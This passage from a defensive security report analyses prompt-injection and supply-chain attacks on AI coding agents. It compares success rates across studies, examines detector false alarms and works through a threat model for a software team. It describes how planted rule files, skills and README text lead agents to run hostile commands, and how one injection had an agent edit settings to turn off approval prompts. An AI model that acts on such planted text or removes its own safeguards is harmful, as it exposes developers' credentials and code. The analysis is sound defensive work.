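### From ranking sessions to raising alerts

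AUROC measures how well a detector ranks sessions, but a security team has to choose a threshold score above which the detector raises an alert. King and colleagues report detection and false-alarm rates for 1,871 sessions with MCP servers, of which 731 were malicious. The last column gives the detection rate with the threshold set so that at most 1% of the non-malicious sessions raised false alarms.

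| Detector and evidence | Detection rate, usual threshold | False-alarm rate, usual threshold | Detection rate, at most 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on system calls | 98.1% | 2.6% | 82.2% |
| XGBoost (decision trees), both kinds | 92.2% | 3.8% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3-80B, shown 14 examples, both kinds | 73.2% | 7.3% | 0.7% |
| Cisco's scanner, tool descriptions only | 15.9% | 16.3% | No adjustable threshold |

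Qwen's detection rate collapsed at the strict threshold because Qwen gave many sessions the same score, and the threshold could not separate them. King and colleagues warn that they set the 1% thresholds on the test sessions themselves rather than on separate data, so a company that chose its threshold in advance might do worse.

The same study tested default rules from Falco, an open-source Linux monitoring tool that compares system calls with a set of rules. King and colleagues reproduced the rules they could apply to their recordings, and every session triggered at least one. If any triggered rule counted as an alert, detection and false-alarm rates were both 100%. The rule about starting a shell fired in 99.3% of harmless sessions and 99.2% of malicious ones. Falco's defaults suit servers, where a new shell or a hidden temporary file is unusual, but Claude Code creates both in normal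 use. A security team would tune these rules before relying on them, so the results show the problem with the default settings rather than how well Falco could perform once tuned.

The trained detectors may also have learned features of the laboratory setup. King and colleagues replaced external network addresses and the names of most temporary files with placeholders, then retrained the Llama detector. Its score on unfamiliar kinds of attack fell from 0.92 to 0.76. Real defenders can use addresses and file names too, so not all of the drop is an artefact of the setup. But the simulated attacks sent data to addresses reserved for documentation and testing, which are easier to recognise than an attacker's real server would be.

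The researchers recorded 592 more sessions using a different model and replacing Claude Code with a small program of their own. Three of the four detectors they tried kept an average score above 0.75, but one fell to 0.66, largely because the new agent often wrote no temporary files. An update to a commercial agent might lower a detector's score in the same way, so a company would need to retest its detector as its agents change.

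The main limitation for a developer's laptop is that King and colleagues excluded agents embedded in editors and desktop applications. Every event recorded in their containers belonged to one agent session, whereas on a laptop the agent's events are mixed with those from the developer's own commands and other programs, and someone must first separate them. The study also scored each completed session separately. If an agent edits a settings file in one session and the planted command runs in a later one, such a detector would score the two events as separate cases.

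### Why most alerts would be false

Even a detector with much lower false-alarm rates can overwhelm a security team, because malicious commands are rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company's agents run 200,000 commands a day and that 2 of these are malicious. A detector catches 95% of malicious commands and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day:

- true alerts = 2 × 0.95 = 1.9
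- false alarms = 199,998 × 0.001 ≈ 200
- share of alerts that are real = 1.9 ÷ (1.9 + 200) ≈ 0.9%

More than 99% of the alerts are false, even though the detector wrongly flags only one in every 1,000 harmless commands. If an analyst spends five minutes on each alert, a day's alerts take about 17 hours. An analyst who dismissed every alert unread would be right more than 99% of the time, which encourages analysts to stop reading alerts, just as approval prompts encourage developers to approve commands without reading them.

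With m malicious commands, h harmless ones, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f, the general formula is:

share of alerts that are real = (m × d) ÷ (m × d + h × f)

Perfect detection (d = 1) would raise the share of alerts that are real only from 0.94% to 0.99%. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could raise only 1.9 false alarms a day, or about one for every 105,000 harmless commands. Two malicious commands a day is a pessimistic assumption. If the company faced two a year, the same detector would raise about 73,000 false alarms and 1.9 true alerts a year.

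The formula also shows why results from a balanced test can mislead. In the test by King and colleagues, 39% of the sessions were malicious, and about 96% of the Llama detector's alerts would have been real at its usual threshold. Suppose the company's 200,000 daily commands form 4,000 sessions of 50 commands, with the two malicious commands in different sessions. At the same rates, the detector would raise about 104 false alarms and 2 true ones, so fewer than 2% of its alerts would be real. At the stricter threshold, it would raise up to 40 false alarms for 1.6 true alerts, so about 4% would be real.

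A second check can make the alerts manageable. In the original example, if the check confirms 90% of the true alerts and only 5% of the false ones, about 1.7 true alerts and 10 false alarms remain, so roughly 15% are real. However, the company misses slightly more attacks. This calculation assumes that the second check makes different mistakes from the first. If both rules react to package installations, the second would add much less.

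### What detection still does well

These numbers are a reason not to alert on every command that looks unusual, but narrower rules can work much better. One such rule checks for files or packages already known to be malicious, and ordinary development work should rarely trigger it. Cobalt Strike, the tool in the *Cuckoo Attack* demonstration, is an obvious candidate for this kind of rule. The rule can miss new malware, however, as shown by the npm campaign that went unnoticed for about two years.

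In the same campaign, Forever Security's software stopped an agent from installing the function-color package, which is the clearest incident evidence of monitoring that worked. The company specialises in AI agents, so the case does not show that a general EDR product would have reacted. The company also reported this single success itself, without a count of the attacks its software missed.

Unusual network destinations are a useful signal but produce more false alarms. In King and colleagues' sessions, the Falco rule for connections to a non-standard port (a numbered channel that web traffic does not normally use) fired in 13.4% of malicious sessions and 4.6% of harmless ones. At these rates, the company with 4,000 sessions a day would get about 184 false alarms for an expected 0.3 true alerts. The rule could support other evidence but should not raise an alert by itself. Another rule fired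 only in malicious sessions, but it matched the reserved test addresses that the researchers used in place of real servers. Destinations are also of little help when stolen data goes to a service that developers use constantly, as it did when the August 2025 Nx malware uploaded secrets to GitHub.

Access to credential stores is a stronger signal if the rule specifies both the file and the program reading it. Falco's general rule for sensitive files fired in every session, partly because ordinary programs read the Linux list of user accounts. There are far fewer innocent reasons for a newly installed package to open the browser's saved passwords or a cryptocurrency wallet. The altered Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace added a key to the list of keys permitted for remote login, a specific change that developers make only occasionally.

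Process trees can also reveal a package installer starting a coding agent, which is unusual. Agents routinely start installers, but the August 2025 Nx malware's installation script started AI tools to search for files. Alerts for this pattern would probably be rare enough to investigate, although no published test gives their false-alarm rate.

Records that raise no alert can still help after an attack. They may show which machines installed a malicious version and which keys it could have read, so that a company can replace those keys first. But someone has to check the records in time, and no one did with Nx's audit log.

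### What an attack paper should report

Readers can judge a paper's assumption about endpoint defences only if the paper describes which defences were running on the victim's machine and what they did. The table lists the minimum a paper should include and applies it to the *Cuckoo Attack* demonstration.

| What to report | Why it matters | The demonstration by Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system and account type | Protections differ between systems and accounts | MacBook Air; account type not given in the setup |
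| Monitoring products, versions and settings, or "none" | Rules and default settings change | None listed |
| Whether each product blocks or only alerts | An alert alone does not stop a command | No product to describe |
| Where the agent runs | A sensor on the laptop may not see into a container or virtual machine | In a code editor on the laptop |
| What the defences did at each stage | A product may miss the file edit but block the download | The attacker's server received a connection; no monitoring results |
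| Follow-up program and network path | A well-known tool or a filtered network can change the result | Cobalt Strike; isolated network with redirected addresses |
| Alerts during the same task without the attack | An alert that also appears in normal work does not identify the attack | Not reported |

For each stage, the paper should report whether the product recorded the event, raised an alert or blocked it. Otherwise, "not detected" can mean either that the product kept no record or that it recorded the event without raising an alert. If the product only alerts, the time between the alert and the theft also matters, because an alert that arrives after a program has copied a key can limit later damage but not prevent the copy.

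The last row requires a control run in which the agent does the same job from an unaltered page. If the EDR product raises the same alert both times, it has reacted to the installation and not to the attack. Researchers should repeat both runs, because an agent may choose different commands each time. One common product with its default settings would be a reasonable start, though it would not represent every company's defences. Licence terms may restrict publishing results for some commercial products. In that case, a free tool such as Sysmon could at least show which events were available to a defender.

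Researchers can meet these requirements without publishing instructions for avoiding detection by reporting which stages raised alerts and sending the details of any gap to the vendor. Those who ran no monitoring should write "we did not test endpoint defences" instead of "the attacker cannot bypass them", because the second phrase may make readers think the attack succeeded against defences that were never present.

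## How threat-model assumptions change measured attack success

An attack success rate depends on which defences the researchers include in the test. If they turn off approval prompts and run no endpoint detector, they measure how often an agent follows planted text, not how often an attacker would succeed against a developer who has both protections.

### AIShellJack and the figure of 84%

For *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu and colleagues built AIShellJack, an automated test framework. It covers 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that real attackers have used. Its 314 test instructions, all for Linux, use commands from an open-source library that the security company Red Canary maintains so that defenders can check whether their monitoring software detects an attack. The researchers removed words that revealed a hostile purpose and presented each instruction as a compulsory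 debugging step.

The researchers put 314 instructions, one at a time, into rule files from a popular public collection, then asked an agent to reorganise a project's code according to the file. They tested every instruction on five projects using Cursor in the mode that picks a language model automatically. On one of these, a TypeScript project, they also tested two named models in both Cursor and GitHub Copilot. They ran each of the 2,826 tests once, with a three-minute limit. Both products could run any command without asking.

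| Editor | Model | Project | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Chosen automatically | Five projects | 66.9% to 84.1% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | TypeScript | 76.8% |
| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | TypeScript | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | TypeScript | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | TypeScript | 41.1% |

The paper also gives 73.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in Cursor and does not explain why the two figures differ. By either figure, Gemini followed far more instructions in Cursor than in Copilot, so the success rate depends on the editor as well as the model.

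An attack counted as successful if the agent ran the target command, even if it didn't complete the intended action. A program checked this by comparing the commands that ran with the expected one, using quite loose matching. Two researchers reviewed a random sample of 339 results, and their judgments matched the program's in 99.1% of cases. They also found that the agent had completed the whole intended action in 89.6% of the successes. If that share also holds for the best result, an 84% success rate, the agent completed the attack in about 75% of those tests.

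The success rate also depends on what the attacker wants. When Cursor chose the model, 91.1% of the instructions to gather information about the machine succeeded, compared with 68.2% of those aimed at credentials and 55.6% of those that sent data out. The researchers tested only nine instructions of the last kind, repeating them on five projects. Stealing a key requires both finding it and sending it off the machine, so a threat model for stolen keys should not use the overall rate.

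Liu and colleagues ran the tests on an Ubuntu virtual machine in Google's cloud and mention no endpoint detector. This omission is especially important because the commands come from a library designed to test such detectors. A security team that had tuned its endpoint detection and response (EDR) product with the same library would probably have caught many of them. The paper reports a 67.6% success rate for "defence evasion", but this shows only that agents ran commands of a kind meant to evade security tools. With no such tool reported on the machine, the result is not enough to support the paper's suggestion that attackers could operate undetected.

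Liu and colleagues argue that their attack does not depend on auto-approval, because the agent can put harmful commands into source code that developers later run. When they tested this on one project, the agent wrote harmful content into a source file in 277 of 314 cases (88.2%). The argument is reasonable, but no developer took part in the test, so the 88.2% does not measure how often someone would have run what the agent wrote.

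### Experiments with other attackers and other criteria

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Takedown*, looked for flaws in the products instead of running a fixed set of attacks. They analysed eight coding agents, whose names they withheld while vendors worked on fixes, and found 15 security issues. By chaining issues, and without any approval from the developer, they got five of the agents to run arbitrary commands and four to send out files from anywhere on the machine.

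The researchers counted an agent among the five if they found one route that worked. They do not report how many attempts this took, so five out of eight is not a success rate of 62.5%. The result shows that a patient attacker could find a working route in more than half of the products in their default settings. One of the eight did not ask for approval by default, and another let the language model decide whether to ask.

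The study assumes one attacker who controls files inside the project and another who can only place material where the agent might retrieve it. Lee and colleagues state that their complete attacks begin with web content, but one of their three detailed examples begins with a file name in a third-party component of the project. Planting that name takes more access than publishing a web page.

Lee and colleagues left out of their list of 15 some other reports that vendors had rejected as intended behaviour. They attribute these rejections largely to their threat model, in which the user triggers the attack through an ordinary action such as searching the web or downloading a repository. The threat-model assumptions that affect an attack's success rate therefore also affect whether vendors count it as a vulnerability.

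In *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested attacks delivered through agent skills. They wrote 81 malicious skills by hand and used a language model to expand the set to 1,070. Each skill contained a harmful step within a code example or settings template, which the agent might copy and run while doing a normal job, rather than a direct order to do something harmful. The researchers tested all 1,070 skills on each of eight combinations of agent and model.

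The agents ran the harmful step for 2.3% to 27.1% of the skills. The paper's headline range is higher, 11.6% to 33.5%, because it includes cases where the agent wrote the harmful code but did not run it. Both ranges assume that the agent has already loaded the skill.

Day and colleagues, who split success into reachability and compliance, used a more cautious test of success. Their planted text told the agent to run a harmless script, and an attack counted only if the script's two markers appeared in the output. With the text in the main README, the attack succeeded in 26.5% to 44.0% of sessions. The rate was highest in simple projects and lowest in those that spread their logic over many connected parts. Across all 1,261 sessions, the rate was about 34%.

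| Experiment | Attacker's position | Approval setting | Endpoint defences | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIShellJack, by Liu and colleagues | Has altered a rule file in the victim's project | Auto-approval on | None reported | The agent ran the target command, even incompletely | 41.1% to 84.1% of instructions |
| Lee and colleagues | Controls project files, or web content that the agent retrieves | Each product's default | None reported | The researchers found a working route that needed no approval | Any command in 5 of 8 agents; theft of any file in 4 of 8 |
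| Qu and colleagues | Has published a skill that the agent has loaded | Not clearly stated for the main tests | None reported | The agent ran the harmful step, confirmed in repeated runs | 2.3% to 27.1% of skills |
| Day and colleagues | Has altered a repository that the victim opened and trusted | Permissive, with no user present | None reported | A harmless script ran and printed two markers | 26.5% to 44.0% of sessions |

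The percentages have different denominators. Liu and colleagues counted instructions, Lee and colleagues counted products, Qu and colleagues counted skills, and Day and colleagues counted repeated sessions with one planted instruction. Only Day and colleagues' percentage directly estimates how likely a given planted instruction is to work when a developer starts a session.

The high pass rates in *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describe how easily the researchers could build a test collection, not how often attacks succeed. The researchers generated malicious skills to test detectors and kept those that passed a check in a test environment. Of the skills that relied on harmful code, 94.5% passed, compared with 75.8% of those that relied on planted instructions. But a skill that failed could be rewritten and rechecked up to three times, and one with planted instructions also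 passed if the agent recognised and refused them.

### How far the 2025 rates still hold

The eight combinations in the 2026 skill experiment include newer models than those tested in AIShellJack. Qu and colleagues counted runs that ended in technical errors, such as timeouts, as failed attacks. The last column gives the rates with those runs excluded.

| Agent | Model | Harmful step ran | Runs with errors | Harmful step ran, errors excluded |
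|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.3% | 0.7% | 2.4% |
| Claude Code | GLM-4.7 | 2.4% | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| Claude Code | MiniMax-M2.5 | 13.3% | 1.5% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.7% | 12.6% | 12.3% |
| OpenHands | GLM-4.7 | 27.1% | 10.1% | 30.1% |
| OpenHands | MiniMax-M2.5 | 25.5% | 64.5% | 71.8% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 3.8% | 61.0% | 9.8% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.2% | 6.5% | 4.5% |

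The recalculated figures may not be better estimates, because the runs that failed may differ from those that finished. But 3.8% is weak evidence that Codex is safe, since only 39% of its runs produced a result.

Most of these rates are far below those from 2025, but this does not show that agents have become that much safer. Both experiments tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. It followed 41.1% of the planted instructions in Copilot and roughly three-quarters in Cursor, but ran the harmful step for only 4.2% of the skills in Gemini CLI. The model was the same, but the editor, the channel, the wording and the definition of success all changed, and any of them could account for the drop.

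Evidence of progress is better for crude instructions. Qu and colleagues also tested skills that ordered the agent to carry out a harmful action after its task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code followed none of the 1,070, whereas the older Claude 4 Sonnet in Cursor had followed 69.1% of AIShellJack's instructions. The two tests used different agents as well as different models, so the improvement may come from either. If the 1,070 skills were independent, zero successes would put the true rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. However, they all derive from 81 originals, so the evidence is weaker than 1,070 independent tests would provide.

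Part of the protection comes from the software around the model. Claude Code reviews permissions and restricts file access, while OpenHands, an open-source agent, relied on the model's judgement in this experiment. Sonnet 4.6 ran the harmful step for 25 skills in Claude Code and 115 in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues conclude that protections like Claude Code's are nearly redundant for a well-trained model, because only five of the skills that Sonnet refused in Claude Code ran in OpenHands. That count excludes skills for which Sonnet wrote the harmful code in Claude Code but did not run it, and these must account for most of the additional cases in OpenHands.

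Some tests still find high attack success rates. The open-weight model that Day and colleagues tested in 2026 followed an undisguised command in up to 44% of sessions. Fu and colleagues measured a rate of 97.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the text arrived as an error message, which is higher than any of AIShellJack's overall rates.

The 84% figure is best read as a result for one product in mid-2025, and nobody should apply it to a current agent without a new test. Liu and colleagues repeated the range of 41% to 84% in their 2026 article, but they were citing the same tests of the same versions. None of the 2026 experiments reran the 314 instructions, so none can replace the 84%. Vendors often publish injection results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Before using such a figure, a team should check the attacker's position, the approval setting, the endpoint defences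 and the definition of success, as for any other experiment.

### From a success rate to a risk

A planted instruction harms a developer only after several things have happened. The agent has to read it and act on it, the developer has to let the action pass, and the endpoint defences have to miss it. For one session, meaning one task that a developer gives to an agent, the chance of a compromise is:

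P(compromise) = P(read) × P(act | read) × P(pass | read, act) × P(miss | read, act, pass)

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(pass | read, act) is the chance that the developer lets the action through when the agent has read the text and tried to obey it. "Miss" means that the defences fail to stop the action in time, so an alert that arrives after a theft still counts as a miss. A sandbox would add another factor to the product.

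Most experiments measure only P(act | read), the probability that the agent acts on a malicious instruction once it has read it. AIShellJack placed the rule file in the project, which made reading almost certain, and used auto-approval, so the developer did not have to approve the agent's actions. Qu and colleagues assumed that the agent had already loaded the skill. Day and colleagues also measured the read rate, which was 86% to 92% in the README tests, but only after the developer had opened the malicious repository, so their figure is not P(read) for an ordinary session.

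Suppose that an agent reads malicious text in one session out of 10,000. It acts on the text with probability 0.84, the developer lets the action pass with probability 0.6, and the endpoint defences miss it with probability 0.7. Liu and colleagues measured the 0.84 with auto-approval on. The other three numbers are invented.

| Protections | Calculation | Expected compromises per 100,000 sessions |
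|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts and endpoint detection | 0.0001 × 0.84 × 0.6 × 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Endpoint detection only (auto-approval on) | 0.0001 × 0.84 × 1 × 0.7 | 5.9 |
| Neither | 0.0001 × 0.84 × 1 × 1 | 8.4 |

Even with neither protection, the expected number is 8.4 per 100,000 sessions rather than 84,000, because most sessions never encounter the attacker's text. Removing both protections multiplies the risk by about 2.4, but that ratio comes entirely from the invented values 0.6 and 0.7. The table therefore illustrates the method and does not show how much approval prompts or EDR reduce risk in practice.

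Changing one number at a time shows that exposure affects the result more than the agent's behaviour does. Replacing 0.84 with 0.41, the bottom of the AIShellJack range, lowers the result from 3.5 to 1.7, so the whole measured range for the agent's behaviour changes the risk by a factor of two. If the agent reads malicious text in one session out of 1,000, the result rises to 35, and at one in 100,000 it falls to 0.35, so a plausible range for exposure changes the risk by a factor of 100. Researchers have nonetheless put most of their effort into measuring the agent's behaviour.

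The 0.6 may well be too favourable. About 86% of the professional testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command, and using that figure instead of 0.6 raises the result from 3.5 to 5.1. The 86% is also only a rough substitute, because the testers did not face a planted instruction in their own project.

### Why the factors depend on one another

The formula is exact only with the conditional probabilities it requires. People estimating a risk usually have averages from separate studies, and multiplying them can give the wrong answer.

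Suppose that developers fall into two equally large groups with the same number of sessions. One group uses auto-approval and lets its agents read widely, so that 1.8 sessions in 10,000 encounter malicious text and every action passes. The other group is cautious, encounters malicious text in 0.2 sessions in 10,000, and lets 20% of harmful actions pass. The averages are the familiar 1 in 10,000 and 0.6. But nine-tenths of the sessions with malicious text belong to the group that approves everything, so the conditional chance of approval is:

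P(pass | read, act) = (1.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (1.8 + 0.2) = 0.92

Using 0.92 instead of 0.6 raises the expected number of compromises from 3.5 to 5.4 per 100,000 sessions. Even an accurate survey of the average developer's habits would give an estimate a third too low, because most of the attacks reach developers whose habits differ from the average.

The attacks create a similar link, because a request that closely resembles normal development work is more likely to get past the model, the developer and the EDR product. In the skill experiment, changes to packages and settings made up 53% of the skills but 72% of those that Sonnet 4.6 ran in Claude Code. The only skill that all three models ran in Claude Code was a short change to a package installer's settings. Developers routinely make such changes, so they would probably approve this one more readily than a random harmful command.

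An agent's action can also disable the safeguard on its next action. In one of Lee and colleagues' demonstrations, approval prompts were on when the session began, but text from a web page led the agent to edit a project settings file, which turned off the approval requirement for the command that followed. The chance of approval for that command was therefore 1, however careful the developer usually was.

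The link can also work against the attacker. In one AIShellJack test, Gemini 2.5 Pro in Cursor described a planted change as sensitive and asked the user to review the commands, but auto-approval was on, so nobody did. A real developer might well have refused after seeing that message, so an agent that would run the commands can still make the developer less likely to approve them. The 0.84 figure may therefore be different in a session with approval prompts.

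A detector's chance of missing an attack also depends on which attacks it faces. Guo and colleagues tested 12 set-ups of skill scanners and found that the share of malicious skills caught by one set-up differed by 66 percentage points between the real samples alone and the whole collection. These scanners inspect skills before use and do not monitor a workstation, but an EDR product's miss rate is also unlikely to be fixed.

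### Attackers who rehearse

In published experiments, researchers usually test a fixed set of attacks and report the average success rate. An attacker has no reason to use an average attack, because they can install the same agent as the victim, try many versions of an attack, and publish only one that works.

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of wording on 20 instructions for collecting data. Changing the developer's request had little effect, with between 15 and 19 of the 20 succeeding. Changing how the rule file introduced the instruction mattered far more, with one version succeeding in none of the 20 tests and another in 19. If they had used the version that never succeeded in their main experiment, they might have concluded that Cursor resisted this kind of attack almost completely.

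The 2.3% for Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code is the share of skills that worked, 25 of 1,070. Qu and colleagues counted a skill only if most of at least three repeated runs confirmed the result, so any one of those 25 would probably work more than half the time against the same version of the agent. For an attacker who has found one, P(act | read) in the formula should therefore be above 0.5, not 0.023. The skill might still fail against a victim with different settings, and a vendor's update could stop it from working.

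The same reasoning applies to other defences that look strong against a fixed set of attacks:

- A scanner caught 90.7% of the malicious skills, but an attacker with access to the scanner could publish one of the 99 that it missed. Of those, 27 also got past a model's own safeguards.
- Only 17 skills got past all three models in Claude Code. Qu and colleagues therefore suggest using several models as a cross-check. This would help against an attacker who had tested only one model, but less against someone who had tested all three.
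- A security policy in a rule file, telling the agent not to run scripts from the repository, cut the success rate in one of Day and colleagues' tests from 25.7% to 10.2%. They warn that an attacker could reword the text to get around it.

Rehearsal can increase compliance while making the planted text less likely to reach an agent. Day and colleagues tried text that imitated the format in which their model receives system messages. When this text was placed at the end of a README, the model complied in 20% of the sessions that reached it, compared with 2% for the same command in plain form. The imitation looks odd to a person, however, so a maintainer who reviews the file may be more likely to remove it before an agent reads it.

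Laboratory conditions can also make an attack look weaker than it is. Day and colleagues point out that if researchers plant files without recording them in the project's version history, the agent can see that the files are new. They believe this lowers measured success rates but did not measure by how much. A real attacker may therefore succeed more often than an attack in a fixed test.

### Worst-case and realistic assumptions

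Security researchers have good reasons to test under worst-case assumptions. A test with auto-approval on separates the agent's behaviour from the developer's mood that day and allows thousands of automated runs. It also shows whether a control still works when the others have failed, which is when a team most needs it. Lee and colleagues would have found fewer flaws for vendors to repair if they had assumed that a careful developer would notice every strange web page.

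Worst-case results are a poor guide to how likely a loss is. Setting all four factors to 1 implies that every session ends in a compromise, which is false and gives a company no way to choose between defences. Reading "84%" as the risk of using Cursor is a smaller version of the same mistake. It could lead a company to spend its budget on a more resistant model when limiting which repositories its agents open might reduce the risk more.

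Realistic assumptions produce estimates that a team can compare with other risks, but the numbers are hard to obtain. A survey average may hide a small group with most of the exposure. Attackers also respond to whatever the estimate leaves out. A team that estimates a tiny risk because nobody has yet targeted its agent may have to revise the figure within a week of the first successful campaign.

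The worst case is the better test of whether a control is sound, provided that researchers apply it to one control at a time and state which others they have removed. Spending decisions are better based on a range of realistic values than on a single product of four guesses. The estimate in the example above is better given as 0.35 to 35 per 100,000 sessions than as 3.5, because the exposure is uncertain by a factor of 100.

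Researchers could narrow the gap between the two approaches by running the same attack with approval prompts on and off, with real developers answering the prompts, and with and without an ordinary EDR product. Each comparison would measure one of the factors that most experiments set to 1. A team with a test environment can run a small version of this itself, using harmless commands and its own agent settings.

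## A threat model worked through for one software team

Suppose a company has 40 developers who maintain a JavaScript package that thousands of other projects install from npm. All 40 use coding agents every day, about half with auto-approval on, and the company runs EDR on their laptops. Eight of the laptops hold a token that can publish new versions of the package.

Gumbley and Ryan, in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*, advise teams like this one to include their coding assistants explicitly in threat modelling. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the same advice. The team has to fill in the threat model itself, and it will have to guess at several entries.

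### Assets and attackers

The team can rank its assets by how many people a theft would hurt. Publishing rights come first, because a malicious release reaches everyone who installs the package. Write access to the repository is second, since a change there may end up in the next release. Cloud keys are third, followed by logged-in sessions and AI service keys. The source code is already public, so a thief gains nothing by copying it. A company with private code would rank its source code much higher.

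This order roughly matches what thieves look for. *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports that the Shai-Hulud worm targeted GitHub tokens and the keys to three large cloud services.

The main attacker is an outsider who can publish web pages, repositories, packages, agent skills, MCP servers and editor extensions under their own accounts. They can also post issues and pull requests on the team's public repository. They have no login to any company system and no right to commit code. They know which agents the team uses, because its rule files are public, and they can test attacks on the same versions. They know about published flaws in those agents but not undisclosed ones. They cannot switch off EDR, though EDR may not recognise what they do.

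The team needs a separate entry for an attacker who has taken over a package it depends on, as happened to axios. This attacker has more access than a publish-only attacker, and different controls work against them.

### What the agents read and what people catch

The team should use its agents' settings and a week of logs to list what the agents read, because developers will not remember every page an agent opened. For an open-source project, the list includes issues and pull requests from strangers, as well as web pages, other people's repositories, rule files, skills, replies from MCP servers and the messages that packages print during installation. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2026), also recommends keeping track of every package an AI tool selected and checking whether the project needs it.

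A review of a skill has to include its dependencies, since Jia and colleagues found that 60% to 78% of the security-relevant skills that other skills depended on were only indirect dependencies. Even a full review can go out of date. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a script named a package without specifying its version. The package could be harmless or not yet exist when a reviewer checked the skill, and the attacker could publish a malicious version later. Specifying an exact version prevents this and takes the skill's author almost no effort.

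The 20 developers who use auto-approval can't be expected to stop a command before it runs. For the other 20, the best available figure comes from Anthropic's experiment, in which about 86% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command. If both groups run the same number of sessions and encounter malicious text equally often, about 93% of harmful actions would get past the developer. Turning off auto-approval for everyone would lower this only to about 86%. The team can check the 86% figure by inserting a harmless but suspicious-looking command into its own agents' requests and counting how many developers refuse it.

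The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend human approval for actions where a mistake could have serious consequences. They want the people who design or run the system, not the agent, to decide which actions those are. They also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this would bar the team's agents from working on the code of a package that thousands of projects install. The team has accepted the risk of using agents there, and its threat model should record that decision.

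EDR covers the company laptops, but the team should assume that it does not cover containers, virtual machines or personal computers until someone has tested it there. The agencies also describe a hijacked agent whose actions look legitimate in the audit logs because it acts under a trusted identity. No published test measures what share of such attacks a commercial EDR product misses, so this entry is a guess.

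### What counts as a loss

Maloyan and Namiot sort attackers' goals into stealing data, inserting code, gaining higher privileges, disrupting work and keeping access. The team turns the goals that matter most to it into events it can check. It counts a loss when a working credential leaves a laptop, when an outsider's unapproved change reaches the repository or a release, or when an attacker's program is still on a machine after the session ends.

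If an agent reads a planted instruction, or even runs a harmless command because of one, the team should record the event as a warning, since it has not caused a loss.

| Entry | This team's answer | Evidence or guess |
|---|---|---|
| Assets, in order | Publishing rights; write access to the repository; cloud keys; sessions and AI keys | Targets of past thefts, including those listed by CISA; the order is a judgement |
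| Main attacker | Can publish under their own name and rehearse; has no login or commit rights | Anyone can open the accounts; the limit on undisclosed flaws is an assumption |
| Second attacker | Controls a package the team uses, for hours or days | Happened to axios, debug, chalk and TanStack |
| What agents read | Web pages, issues, pull requests, other repositories, rule files, skills, MCP replies, package messages | Agent settings and a week of logs |
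| Sessions that meet malicious text | 1 in 100,000 (range: 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000,000) | Guess, informed by Nakibly and Babo's search of GitHub |
| Agent acts on the text | 25% (range: 2% to over 50%) | Guess within the range of the 2026 experiments; higher if the attacker rehearses |
| Developer lets it pass | 100% with auto-approval, 86% without | Anthropic's experiment; not yet tested on this team |
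| EDR fails to stop it | 70% (range: 30% to 100%) | Guess |
| EDR coverage | Company laptops only | Company inventory; containers need their own test |
| Loss | A working credential leaves; an unapproved change gets in; an attacker's program remains | The team's decision |
| Cost of a loss | 30 staff-days per laptop; 1,000 more for a malicious release | Guess; leaves out harm to users |
| Next review | A fixed date, or earlier if a listed change occurs | The team's decision |

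Another team can keep the first column and replace the other two. The third column shows which entries a test could improve, so it matters most when someone wants to use a number from the table.

### An estimate for one year

If each of the team's 40 developers starts 10 agent sessions a day on 220 working days a year, the team runs 88,000 sessions a year. Nakibly and Babo found one hidden attack per half a million READMEs and one per 3.3 million issues, pull requests and comments. At those rates, an agent that reads 20 such texts in a session would encounter an attack in about one session in 25,000 if it reads READMEs, or one in 165,000 if it reads issues, pull requests and comments. One in 100,000 lies between these rates, but it is still a guess because the search did not measure how often agents read each page.

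With the middle value of each entry, the chain of probabilities gives:

88,000 × 0.00001 × 0.25 × 0.93 × 0.7 ≈ 0.14 compromised laptops a year

The estimate of 0.14 successful attacks a year is about one every seven years. Varying only the exposure across its range gives estimates from more than one a year to one in 70 years. The estimate is too uncertain to predict when an attack will succeed, but it is useful for comparing controls. For example, turning off auto-approval for everyone lowers it only from 0.14 to 0.13.

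The estimate covers planted text only, so the team needs a separate one for malicious packages and extensions.

### Moving publishing rights off laptops

At present, a thief who compromises a random laptop has a 20% chance of finding a publishing token (8 ÷ 40). Suppose that there is a further 2% chance that they get a malicious change past the reviewers and into a release. If the thief uses every token they find, the average cost of a compromise is:

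30 + (0.20 + 0.02) × 1,000 = 250 staff-days

If the team removes the tokens from the laptops, only the 2% remains and the total falls to 30 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 50 staff-days. The table compares this with opening strangers' repositories only in containers that hold no company credentials. The comparison assumes that these repositories account for 80% of harmful encounters, which is another guess, and that the containers work.

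| Change | Compromised laptops a year | Staff-days per compromise | Expected staff-days a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 250 | 35 |
| Publishing rights moved off laptops | 0.14 | 50 | 7 |
| Containers for strangers' repositories | 0.028 | 250 | 7 |
| Both | 0.028 | 50 | 1.4 |

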